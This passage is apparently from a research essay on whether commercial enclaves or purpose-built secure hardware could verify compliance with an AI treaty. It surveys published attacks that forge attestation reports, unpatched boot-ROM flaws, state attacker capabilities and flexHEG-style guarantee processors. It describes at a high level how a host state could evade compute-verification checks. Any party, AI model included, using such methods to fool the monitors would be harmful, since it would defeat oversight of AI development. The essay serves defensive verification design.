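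Other flaws remain until the owner replaces the chips. MilanLaunchy and the voltage glitch on AMD's first three server generations both target boot ROMs, which updates cannot change. Inspectors can exclude such chips, but a host state may have bought tens of thousands of them and expect to use them for years.

Vendors sometimes decline to act. Shen and Qin reported BadFuse, which extracts the root secret from a Milan processor, on 8 April 2026. AMD replied three weeks later that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket", because the attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which relies on a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

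The reply describes the attack correctly but doesn't mention why it matters, which is that BadFuse defeats the versioned keys AMD's 2021 remedy for that flaw relied on. AMD could not have repaired existing chips, but it could have warned customers that a Milan processor's attestation no longer proves which firmware it runs. For MilanLaunchy, AMD advised rewriting the motherboard's flash chip with official firmware. That helps a buyer who suspects tampering during delivery, but not inspectors whose adversary owns the machine.

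Vendors have also declined to release fixes for many physical attacks, including VoltPillager, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. On 28 October 2025, AMD said it would not release one for TEE.fail, which became public that month.

Vendors sometimes fix physical attacks even when they consider them outside their threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that could run code on the security processor but required physical access. AMD said the attack was outside its threat model but released fixes, dated 2 December 2025 for Zen 3 and some Zen 4 servers. A vendor may do this if it can easily fix the flaw in firmware, which is not an option for TEE.fail.

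PowerHooK recovers encryption keys from a processor's power readings. AMD called it another way to exploit known weaknesses and, as a defense, pointed to a setting that SEV-SNP already supports. Treaty inspectors would have to know about such settings and insist that they be used.

### How long machines were exposed

Vendors tend to measure their speed from when a flaw is reported to when it is fixed. A host state that discovers a flaw on its own can exploit it for much longer, potentially from the product's launch until inspectors reject unpatched machines.

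Plundervolt affected SGX processors from the first generation, which Intel launched in 2015. Intel took six months to fix the flaw, but it had existed for at least four years. An immediate fix would have shortened the exposure by at most an eighth.

AMD took three to four months to fix Fabricked. Researchers demonstrated the attack on Zen 5 servers, which had gone on sale in October 2024 and so were exposed for about 13 months before the fix of 26 November 2025. AMD also issued a fix for Zen 3 processors, which were exposed for more than four and a half years if they had the same flaw from the start.

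These periods also overlap. *SGX.Fail* lists the MMIO Stale Data flaw, disclosed in 2022, which affected all eight Intel generations in the survey, back to 2015. It could leak the keys that SGX uses to protect an enclave's stored secrets, including the attestation key. In hindsight, an owner who installed every update the day it appeared still had an SGX machine with a serious flaw throughout those seven years.

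Mior can forge attestation reports for AMD's Zen 5 servers, and it worked on firmware from both before and after the fix for Fabricked. If the flaw Mior exploits was there at launch, no Zen 5 server was fully protected against forged reports until at least August 2026, almost two years after the first ones went on sale.

Nobody has shown that a state knew about any of these flaws early. But a machine that passes attestation with every update installed can still have flaws that vendors do not know about or have not yet fixed, and in the past there have always been some. Inspectors should therefore treat full patching as protection against published attacks, not as evidence that the machine was secure when it signed its report.

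### Whether newer generations are safer

The counts in SGX.Fail look encouraging at first. The survey listed nine attacks, or groups of related attacks, that needed a fix from Intel, and newer processors were vulnerable to fewer of them:

| Intel generation | Year | Attacks that affected it, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Skylake, Kaby Lake, Coffee Lake | 2015 to 2017 | 8 |
| Coffee Lake Refresh, Whiskey Lake | 2018 and 2019 | 7 |
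| Comet Lake | 2020 | 4 |
| Ice Lake | 2021 | 4 |
| Rocket Lake | 2021 | 2 |

Part of this improvement is real, because Intel removed Foreshadow and several related flaws from its later designs. But researchers had seven years to study Skylake and only about one to study Rocket Lake. Skylake's eight attacks amount to roughly one a year, so Rocket Lake's two in its first year are not obviously a better rate. One of those two, ÆPIC Leak, did not affect the older designs.

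AMD's record is mixed too. Zen 4 and Zen 5 block MilanLaunchy, but Zhang and colleagues found that StackWarp affects every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5, and Schlüter and Shinde found that RMPocalypse affects every processor with SEV-SNP. Skyfall exploited gaps in AMD's fix for the Transient Scheduler Attacks. According to The Hacker News, researchers reported those attacks in June 2024. AMD disclosed them 13 months later and issued new microcode in August 2026 to address the gaps.

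The number of published flaws depends on how many exist and how hard researchers look for them. For example, many researchers might study a chip with 20 flaws and find 10% of them in a year, or two, while a few study a chip with 40 flaws and find 2%, or about one. The second chip would appear safer despite having twice as many flaws.

Researchers have focused on particular products for several reasons. Kisand and Randmets suggest that Intel accounts for most of the published flaws because it promises so much of SGX and TDX that any leak is a notable result. In 2023, AMD published part of its security processor's firmware. Shen and Qin recount that another researcher, Dohrmann, then found several flaws in it, including typing errors and missing checks on input. These mistakes existed before the publication, and AMD could fix them once someone had pointed them out. Much of AMD's recent count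 also comes from one group at ETH Zurich, whose members worked on RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior. If that group had studied TDX instead, the two companies' records might look quite different.

Totals from vendors' own bulletins are even harder to interpret. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* on 11 November 2026 that Intel and AMD had just published more than 50 advisories covering over 200 vulnerabilities. Many were in AMD's graphics products and have little to do with enclaves, but the list also included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software. Some of the vulnerabilities had no fix yet. A large total may mean that a product is poor, or that its maker searches thoroughly and reports what it finds.

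Reviews by outside experts with the vendor's help give better evidence, because the reviewers can examine parts that academics have to reverse-engineer. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) reports such a review by two Google security teams. The teams found that AMD's firmware could reveal a virtual machine's launch secrets after the virtual machine had been shut down, and that the code for checking signatures could write outside its assigned memory. They also described an attack on the table that records who owns each page of memory.

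That review examined the right component, but three years later RMPocalypse broke the same table, including on the processor generation already on sale in 2022. The reviewers had concentrated on the firmware, whereas RMPocalypse exploited how the security processor and the main cores interact during start-up.

Google reviewed TDX together with Intel and published the results in 2023, the year TDX reached the market. The reviewers confirmed ten security flaws. A year later, TDXdown defeated TDX's protection against single-stepping.

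## What published breaks say about state attackers

Google's reviewers had Intel's cooperation, but most of the people who broke these products worked in small research teams with machines anyone can buy. Two people carried out BadFuse, and the parts for the DDRop interposer cost $159. It seems to follow that a state, with more people, money, access and secrecy, could do at least as much. This sets a lower bound on what states can do, and it depends on four claims:

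- The published attacks really broke the products, in ways that matter for a treaty.
- A state can repeat what a small research team has done.
- A host state would work under conditions at least as good as the researchers had.
- The same attack, or an equivalent one, works on the machines the treaty covers.

The demonstrations are mostly sound. Some took shortcuts; the Skyfall team, for example, altered the victim's operating system. But the results that would hurt inspectors most didn't need the victim's cooperation. Intel's own server accepted a report forged by van Schaik and colleagues, and Fabricked and DDRop made genuine chips sign false measurements.

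Repeating an attack is also much easier than inventing it, because researchers publish their methods and often their code. The skills are rare, but states recruit from the same universities as the research teams, and BadFuse came from a Chinese state research institute. A state with enough AI chips to worry its rivals probably has people with these skills, though a small country might not.

The host is in a better position to attack than researchers are in most respects, since it owns the machines and controls their firmware. However, researchers can choose an easy target, as in Fabricked, and work without inspectors nearby. A host would have to attack whatever hardware models it had declared and then return the machines to service looking normal.

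Whether a published attack will still work is less certain. Nobody can patch existing chips against TEE.fail, DDRop or BadFuse, so a state can repeat those attacks. But once a vendor has patched a flaw, its publication shows only what a state could have done before the patch. To break a fully patched machine, the state needs a flaw that nobody has published. Researchers have kept finding new flaws in supposedly up-to-date machines, so more probably exist, though this may not hold for a redesigned product.

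### How a research team compares with an intelligence agency

RAND, a US research organisation, introduced a scale of attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five levels of "operational capacity" (OC), based on what an attacker can spend on a single operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the same scale:

| Level | People and time | Budget | Typical attacker |
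|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal group |
| OC4 | 100 people from various professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people from various professions, several years | Up to $1 billion | A leading state, for its few top priorities |

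The equipment for most published attacks on enclaves would fit the budget of OC1 or OC2, but the attacks took more labour than those categories have. An attack that takes five researchers a year is as much work as ten professionals would do in six months, so it belongs in OC3. An OC4 operation has 20 times as much labour, and an OC5 operation lasting three years has 600 times as much.

An attacker with 20 times the labour probably won't find 20 times as many flaws, because the easiest ones are found first. But RAND's top level also assumes expertise years ahead of public research, and access that a state has built up over decades. A state that already has a chip laboratory doesn't pay for it again with each operation. RAND therefore warns that the full cost of developing an attack is a poor guide to whether a state can afford it.

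According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. These states save OC5 operations for a handful of priorities, and secretly breaking an AI treaty could well be one of them. The OC scale assumes that attackers must first get into another organisation. A state that hosts the chips can skip that step and spend its whole budget on attacking them.

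### What a state could add

States have some advantages that universities lack. Ansari describes laboratories that can open a chip, probe its internal wires and edit its circuits with a focused ion beam, but argues that even a very capable state could not economically edit thousands of chips one by one.

That is a good argument about altering chips, but a laboratory may learn something from one chip that applies to many others, such as the secret that all Milan processors share.

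A state might also steal the design files. Schlüter and colleagues were unable to test whether TDX is vulnerable to an attack like Fabricked, but a state with Intel's internal documents could look for one. RAND lists Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In Microsoft's case, a criminal group called Lapsus$ stole source code.

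Governments can also put pressure on manufacturers. Gloria Z lists leverage over hardware vendors as one difference between a state and a dishonest cloud provider. A government could order a company to hand over a certifying key and keep quiet about it.

If the parties develop special hardware for the treaty, the host might help design it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a protective enclosure that a state has secretly made vulnerable to one type of laser attack. Its components could also interfere with each other electrically, but only under conditions the state knows about. Other parties would find it very hard to rule out such flaws.

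Ansari considers supply-chain compromise a more serious threat than laboratory attacks on individual chips. A backdoor added during design, packaging or fabrication reaches the whole production run. The experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study thought such attacks were much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack the necessary physical access or relationships with manufacturers. University teams also lack this access and these relationships, so their publications provide little evidence about this threat.

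Finally, a state can keep its discoveries secret. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits, which use flaws the vendor does not know about. The exploits and their underlying flaws survived for 6.9 years on average. In a typical year, outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile. At that rate, a flaw has a 75% chance of staying secret for five years. These were software flaws, and outsiders may find hardware flaws sooner, as the two nearly simultaneous reports of Foreshadow suggest.

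### What well-resourced attackers have done to hardware

In December 2013, the magazine *Der Spiegel* published a leaked catalogue of spying tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), dating from around 2008. One of the tools was a small circuit board for Dell servers that connected to the processor's debugging interface. The agency would intercept a server during delivery, remove the motherboard and attach the device. The catalogue listed the hardware and installation at $500. Hidden boards in servers were therefore a standard product about 17 years before Battering RAM. These servers had no enclaves, so the tool doesn't show that the NSA could break one.

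In February 2015, the Russian security company Kaspersky described the Equation Group, which outside researchers widely link to the NSA. The group could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from more than a dozen brands, so its code survived even if the owner erased the drive and reinstalled everything. Kaspersky traced the group's activity to at least 2001. A Kaspersky researcher told Reuters that nobody could have rewritten the firmware using public information alone. That may be too strong, since a hobbyist had modified a drive's firmware by reverse engineering in 2013. But doing so for a dozen brands would be far easier with the manufacturers' documents.

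The closest parallel to an enclave attack is Operation Triangulation, which Kaspersky discovered on its own employees' iPhones in 2023. The attackers bypassed a hardware-based memory protection by writing to registers that Apple had not documented and that its software did not use. Each write had to include the correct output of a secret hash function. Kaspersky guessed that the feature was for testing or debugging, or that Apple had included it by mistake, but could not explain how the attackers had learned of it. The earliest traces of the campaign dated from 2019. The campaign is evidence of a very capable attacker, but it does not prove that a state was responsible, and Kaspersky did not blame a particular government.

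Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND also reports that states have developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them.

### Who learns of a flaw first

Governments may also learn of flaws that other people find. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network hardware and software to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days of learning about them. It also bars people from giving details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Researchers at the Atlantic Council reported in 2023 that bodies linked to China's civilian intelligence service could receive these reports. If a flaw reported this way were embargoed for as long as ÆPIC Leak was, the government could have about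 eight months to use it.

Other governments keep flaws secret as well. US agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or save it for their own operations.

On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly told the US government and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not name any algorithms, so the announcement is not evidence that the signatures on attestation reports are weak. But the US government knew about the weaknesses before the public did, and the companies warned that laboratories elsewhere might find them too.

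### Searching for flaws with AI

AI could make such discoveries more common. In 2026, AI systems at Google and Anthropic independently found a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. The flaw was introduced in April 2008 and had gone unreported for 18 years. It could let an attacker start an unapproved operating system even with the machine's start-up checks on, though a host state would gain little from it because it already controls its servers' firmware. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports that Google's system flagged the flaw in May and that an unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September from the source code alone.

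Finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack are different skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined both skills in Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend at building attacks.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations published 262% more serious vulnerabilities than in a typical month of 2025, but companies were also spending much more to look for them. In curl, a heavily audited program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

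The evidence above all concerns software, but it is relevant to enclaves because many of their flaws have been in code, such as AMD's security-processor firmware. AI may help less with voltage glitches or undocumented circuits, where progress depends on physical experiments. AI has also helped find mathematical weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although no production system was affected.

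Defenders can use the same tools, and they have an advantage because vendors own the source code and chip designs. A vendor can search a design for flaws before manufacturing the chip, when every mistake can still be fixed. Gloria Z thinks AI both raises the standard that enclaves must meet and speeds up repairs.

AI may make new hardware safer, but it may also make chips already in use harder to trust, because it can help attackers find boot ROM flaws that vendors cannot patch. Even fixable flaws take time to repair. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the EDK II fix could take months to reach machines.

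### From one machine to thousands

Cheating on a treaty takes much more than breaking one machine in a laboratory. Researchers need an attack to work on one test server, either once or, for a careful paper, a thousand times, while a host might need it to work on thousands of servers for years, through repairs, firmware updates and inspections.

Large AI systems break down often. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Hardware caused most of the unexpected interruptions. If a host had hidden interposers in all its servers, repair staff would soon find them. But frequent breakdowns would also give the host an innocent excuse whenever a server missed a check.

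The difficulty of scaling up depends on the attack:

| Method | Work for each extra server | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware, as in Mior | Little, if the host can automate it | The firmware itself, or a patch that suddenly stops the attack |
| Extracting the chip's keys | Minutes to about a day | Staff who did the work; sometimes altered fuses |
| Interposer on the memory bus | Opening the case and fitting a board | The board, while it is in place |
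| Editing the chip's circuits | Long work in a specialised laboratory | Physical damage to the chip |
| Backdoor from the factory | None | People at the manufacturer, or comparison with the approved design |

The number of people involved matters too, because any of them might defect or talk. Suppose each person has a probability p of exposing the secret in a given year. With n people, the chance that it gets out within t years is

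1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If p is 0.1%, ten people have a 5% chance of being exposed within five years, and 300 people have a 78% chance. The 0.1% is illustrative, and people in the same organisation do not act independently. But a state would still prefer an attack that a few engineers can automate to one that needs technicians in every data centre. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that a covert state operation could involve hundreds of people, and that intelligence work and random inspections would still limit what the operation could do.

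Large secrets come out, but often slowly. Dozens of Volkswagen employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests, and the company sold about 11 million of them before US regulators exposed the scheme in 2015. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. An AI developer can train a major model in a few months, so a defector who comes forward after several years may be too late.

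The inspectors would also have a state's resources, so they may have more immediate ways to catch the host. They could buy the same chips, look for the same flaws and try to recruit the host's engineers. The host could never be sure which of its methods they had discovered, and using one might expose the whole violation.

However, in a treaty between two major powers, each side would be both inspector and host. An agency that found a flaw could report it and make the treaty safer, or keep it secret and use it for spying or cheating. The inspectors' laboratories would help verification only if their governments chose to use them that way.

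### A minimum but no maximum

The published attacks establish a minimum for what a state attacker could do. A technically competent host can forge reports from AMD's Milan processors. It can do the same on Intel TDX servers if it can attach a device to the memory bus. It could have used Mior on AMD's Zen 5 servers until it installed the fix. These conclusions rest on working demonstrations, so they don't depend on guesses about secret agencies. The demonstrations don't show that any state has used these attacks, or that it could have kept a large violation hidden.

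We could estimate an upper limit on state attackers' abilities only if people with a state's laboratories, the manufacturers' design files and several years to work tried to break an enclave, failed, and reported the failure honestly. Intelligence agencies don't normally publish their failures, and university teams cannot run the same test.

Expert opinion does not settle what state attackers can do. The 32 experts RAND interviewed, six of them government security specialists, agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers could do than about what weaker attackers could do. Side channels were among the most disputed subjects.

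Cryptographers face a similar problem, since they cannot prove that nobody will ever break a widely used cipher. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in their joint statement that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." An enclave that skilled teams had attacked for ten years without success would deserve some trust, but no commercial enclave has such a record.

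## Commercial enclaves or purpose-built secure hardware

Treaty negotiators who accept this record could still rely on commercial enclaves while the vendors repair them, or they could commission new hardware designed for inspections.

### The case for improving what exists

Gloria Z argues for commercial enclaves in a June 2026 essay, written independently during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Data centres already have enclaves, and companies such as Apple, Google and WhatsApp use them for private AI services. These companies want to prove that even they cannot read a customer's conversations. The customer's app requests an attestation report and checks it before sending any data. A treaty inspector would do much the same, so governments could add their checks to a system that companies already pay for.

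The essay also argues that a long list of flaws doesn't prove an approach is hopeless, because complex systems always have bugs and researchers can find and fix them. Even so, it calls today's enclaves "unacceptably vulnerable" for a treaty. Its main concern is auditability. If outsiders cannot check how a chip was designed and made, attestation only moves their trust from the host to the manufacturer. Inspectors probably couldn't accept that if every manufacturer were based in the same country.

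Commercial demand will lead vendors to fix some flaws but not all. Gloria Z concedes that a company gains little by making its service robust against extreme adversaries. Vendors have patched most software attacks but declined to fix many physical ones. Some blockchain networks responded to the physical attacks by asking where a machine was located, which is cheaper than requiring a better chip. Vendors may therefore leave unfixed the flaws that matter most when a state owns the hardware.

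### A second processor in a sealed box

The best-developed alternative is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned researchers to study. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a small "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The processor checks what the AI chip is doing and signs statements about it. The enclosure surrounds both chips and their memory, and erases the signing key if someone breaks in. The enclosure could also destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

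In the preferred design, all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor's part of the system on their way to the AI chip. Inspectors can then treat the AI chip as a black box. They need to understand the small processor, whose design would be public, but not Nvidia's secret firmware.

A treaty might limit how many operations may go into training one model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains how the guarantee processors could keep count across many GPUs. Each processor counts its own GPU's operations and attaches the count to any data it sends. Simply adding these counts together would count some operations twice. If GPU A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to GPU B, which performs another 1,000 and sends it back, B reports a total of 3,000. A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The processors therefore keep a separate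 entry for each GPU and change it only when a higher number arrives. A's log then shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a total of 3,000.

For a million GPUs, the log would be about 30 megabytes. The guarantee processor could sign a statement that the total was below the limit, so inspectors would not need to see the log. A host could still try to disguise the results of earlier training as ordinary data, so auditors would have to check samples of what enters the system.

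### Which attacks it would stop

Page-table attacks, single-stepping and speculative leaks require the host's software to run on the same processor as its target. The host's software would not run on the guarantee processor, so these attacks would no longer reach the key that signs reports. Memory interposers would fail too, as long as the memory was inside the enclosure and nobody breached it.

Voltage attacks are harder to rule out because power must come from outside. The designers call for glitch detectors and for processors that repeat each other's work and compare results. Firmware bugs also remain possible. The code would be smaller and open to review, but it would have to detect forbidden workloads, and a host could look for ones it misclassifies.

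Several governments would have to approve each update, so none could install a malicious version alone. But this requirement could delay urgent repairs, and every government that reviewed a repair would learn about the flaw before all the machines had been fixed.

The enclosure is difficult to engineer. Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving a gap for an attacker's probe. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that much of the research on tamper protection concerns smartcards and other low-power chips. They also warn about false alarms. If one enclosure in 1,000 gave a false alarm each year, a data centre with 10,000 of them would have ten unexplained incidents a year, any of which might be a failed attack.

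Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible but say early versions may have to compromise on security. *Technical Options* says states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

### How secure is secure enough?

*Technical Options* argues that the hardware can be vulnerable to some attacks as long as it makes cheating expensive and risky enough that most states would rather comply. Random inspections, intelligence agencies and rewards for whistleblowers would make cheating riskier.

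This standard is sensible, but the report illustrates it with a poor example. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system and did not stop the secret Soviet programme, yet the report says that the convention made cheating riskier through impromptu inspections. The gains from cheating might also be very large if a state expected advanced AI to give it a decisive military advantage.

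Ansari reaches a similar standard by dividing attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid rules would mostly look for weak firmware. Well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups might also measure a chip's power use or glitch its voltage. For both groups, the hardware only has to make cheating cost more than complying. Ansari falls back on tamper evidence only against states, which can open chips and edit their circuits.

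Tamper evidence works well with random inspection. Gloria Z roughly estimates that 100 GPUs, 1% of a large data centre, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict limit in a treaty MIRI has drafted. If a host tampered with 100 of its 10,000 GPUs and inspectors examined 300 at random, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered GPU, but they would still have to recognise the damage. Researchers have reportedly defeated some of the seals used during the Cold War, though defeating seals across a large share of a data centre without being noticed would be much harder.

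However, tamper evidence detects only attacks that leave marks. Fabricked and Mior forged AMD's reports by changing firmware settings, and a voltage glitch can reveal a key without damaging the chip. Seals on today's servers would not stop the firmware attacks. Ansari's standard therefore suits hardware that already blocks software attacks, so that a host has to break something physical.

### The record of sealed security modules

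Banks have used sealed processors for decades to protect the keys behind cash machines. The early ones were metal boxes that lost their secrets when someone opened the lid. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes what followed:

- Attackers could drill through the lid, so manufacturers added light and tilt sensors.
- Manufacturers then set the electronics in epoxy resin, but an attacker with a few minutes alone could scrape it away with a knife and attach a probe.
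- IBM wound fine wire around the electronics before adding the resin. Cutting the wire erased the keys.

The IBM 4758, which cost about $4,000, improved on this with four overlapping layers of zigzag conductors. It erased its keys if it became too cold, because chilled memory keeps its contents for minutes without power. It also had a radiation sensor, metal shielding and a filter on its power supply. It was the first device to reach level 4, the highest grade in the US government's standard for such modules. As of November 2001, nobody had published a physical attack on it.

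That year, Richard Clayton and Mike Bond extracted its keys without physically attacking the enclosure. In a simulated bank, they targeted a key used to calculate customers' PINs (Clayton and Bond, 2003). IBM's banking software let them export strong keys encrypted with a much weaker one, and they found the weak key by trying possible values on a $995 circuit board. According to the University of Cambridge, an insider needed 20 minutes with the device, permission for one ordinary command and about two days of computing. IBM released a fix in February 2002.

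The attack shows that secrets can be extracted from a sealed device through the commands it accepts, without breaching the enclosure. It worked only on 4758s running that banking software, but a guarantee processor would accept far more complicated input than a bank's key store, including descriptions of AI workloads and regular updates.

Purpose-built secure hardware has a better record against physical attacks than any commercial enclave. In April 2025, *Technical Options* identified four products with the top rating, from IBM and Private Machines, and no published break of any of them. But the manufacturers reveal little about their defences, and far fewer researchers have studied these products than Intel's processors, so the lack of published breaks may simply mean that universities have not tried very hard to find them.

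Smartcards have had more attention, and certification has sometimes missed their flaws. In 2010, the hardware hacker Christopher Tarnovsky described opening an Infineon security chip and reading data from its internal wires with a fine needle, after about six months of work. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab recovered a signing key from a popular security token by measuring the electromagnetic signals from its Infineon chip. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification reviews. These were small chips built mainly for security, like flexHEG's guarantee processor.

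### Open designs

Secrecy helps explain how such flaws can last so long, and open designs are meant to solve that problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) names three open-source projects that such hardware might use directly. One of them, seL4, is a kernel, the core of an operating system. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners launched in 2019, is a design for a small security chip. Caliptra is a security block that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia designed to go inside larger data-centre chips. It checks the first code a chip runs and gives the chip an identity for attestation.

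Commercial interest in these projects supports Gloria Z's position, since some products, including Chromebooks, already use open security chips. If more processors included Caliptra, outsiders could review a part that is now usually secret. But Caliptra does not encrypt a server's main memory or isolate its virtual machines, so attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop could still work.

OpenTitan and Caliptra are also too new to have a long record of surviving attacks. Publishing a design lets more people look for mistakes but does not ensure that anyone will, and Aarne and Petrie say that such projects usually have limited resources. A public design also does not prove that the chip in a particular server matches it.

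### Lessons from inspecting warheads

Nuclear inspectors have faced this last problem since the early 1990s. They can measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a real warhead, but the full measurements would reveal secrets about its design. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurements, analyses them internally and shows only a pass or fail.

Both sides have to trust the same device. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) explains that the host needs to know the device will not leak secrets, while the inspectors need to know that the displayed result is authentic. A host who builds the device might hide a switch that makes it pass anything, and an inspector who builds it might hide a transmitter.

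In the early 2000s, Russian inspectors visiting the United States were shown a green light as confirmation that weapon components were real. One of them said that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery, according to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019).

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) reviewed almost thirty years of work on such devices and found none that both sides would accept, which they attribute to a lack of trust in the electronics. Designers often praised simplicity but rarely achieved it. For example, one American system used five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP.

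Kütt and Glaser instead built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has only 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped all of them from photographs. Nobody had yet thought of such warhead inspections when the processor was designed, so it is also implausible that its designers planted a backdoor for cheating in them. The prototype sorted the energies of gamma rays into 12 groups, compared the counts with those from a reference object, and detected subtle differences in two to three minutes.

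AI hardware is far more complex. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as the 6502. A 6502 would also be too slow to monitor an H100. Even if it processed one byte per tick of its one-megahertz clock, it would need more than 11 days to read a one-terabyte model.

A guarantee processor would have to be somewhere in between. *Technical Options* says it should ideally be fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell GPU. That would allow better checks but make the processor much harder to inspect. Designers could reduce this conflict by having a very simple chip hold the key and sign the reports while a faster one analysed the workload. Inspectors could then examine the signing chip thoroughly, but they would still depend on the faster chip for the accuracy of the reports. Some other verification methods do not need a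 mutually trusted chip.

### Who makes the chip

If the parties share a chip, one of them could sabotage it during design. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival states could design the hardware together and justify every choice to each other. Joint design would be most useful for the enclosure, because engineers have better methods for checking chip logic and software than physical defences.

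States that could not cooperate this closely might each supply a guarantee processor. The two processors would do the same work, and the device would stop if their results differed. Neither side would need to trust the other's processor, but both would have to trust the enclosure and the circuit that compares the results. The arrangement would also let either side shut down the other's AI chips by deliberately making its own processor return wrong results.

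The factory needs checking too. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, resident inspectors from each bloc, and tests by someone other than the manufacturer. Inspectors would also take about one finished device in 1,000 for extensive testing and compare some of those chips with the design in microscopic detail. If they examine a fraction p of the devices in this way, and n devices contain a backdoor, the chance of picking at least one bad device is

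1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If inspectors examined one device in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one bad device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10% chance if there were 100. Gloria Z estimates that 100 GPUs could be enough for a serious violation. To have a 95% chance of picking at least one of 100 bad devices, inspectors would have to examine about 3% of all devices. That might be affordable if they destroyed only the guarantee processors and not the AI chips.

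Inspectors also have to be able to recognise a backdoor. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a manufacturer could weaken a chip's random number generator by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, without altering the visible layout. Other researchers later detected such changes with an electron microscope, but inspectors would have to know to look for them, which is another reason to keep the chip small.

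### Who holds the root keys

Even a perfectly made chip is of little use if someone else has a copy of its key. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of commercial enclaves to accept, because AMD, Intel and Nvidia create or certify the keys in their own chips.

One solution is for the chip to create its own key from a physically unclonable function, a circuit that measures tiny differences left by manufacturing. For example, memory cells with the same design differ slightly, so each tends to settle at either 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and the resulting pattern is particular to that chip. The chip turns this pattern into a secret key every time it starts, so the factory never has to supply one.

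The same idea can protect the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues describe walls whose electrical properties determine the key. Drilling a hole changes those properties, so the device can no longer recreate the key. This works without a battery, unlike sensors that must stay on. But reading the walls may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so designers would probably want active sensors as well. The key also passes through ordinary circuits while the device uses it, and a well-equipped laboratory might read it there.

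Somebody still has to record which keys belong to genuine devices. *Technical Options* suggests that each party watching production publish its own list of the devices' public keys, so that anyone could compare the lists. Inspectors would then accept only keys on their own side's list, and a certificate stolen from the manufacturer would no longer be enough to pass off a fake device as genuine. The lists protect against false entries but not against a backdoor that later leaks a device's private key.

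The table compares the options. The column for flexHEG describes a design, whereas the first two describe products that people have attacked.

| | Commercial enclave | Certified security module | FlexHEG as proposed | 6502-type device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
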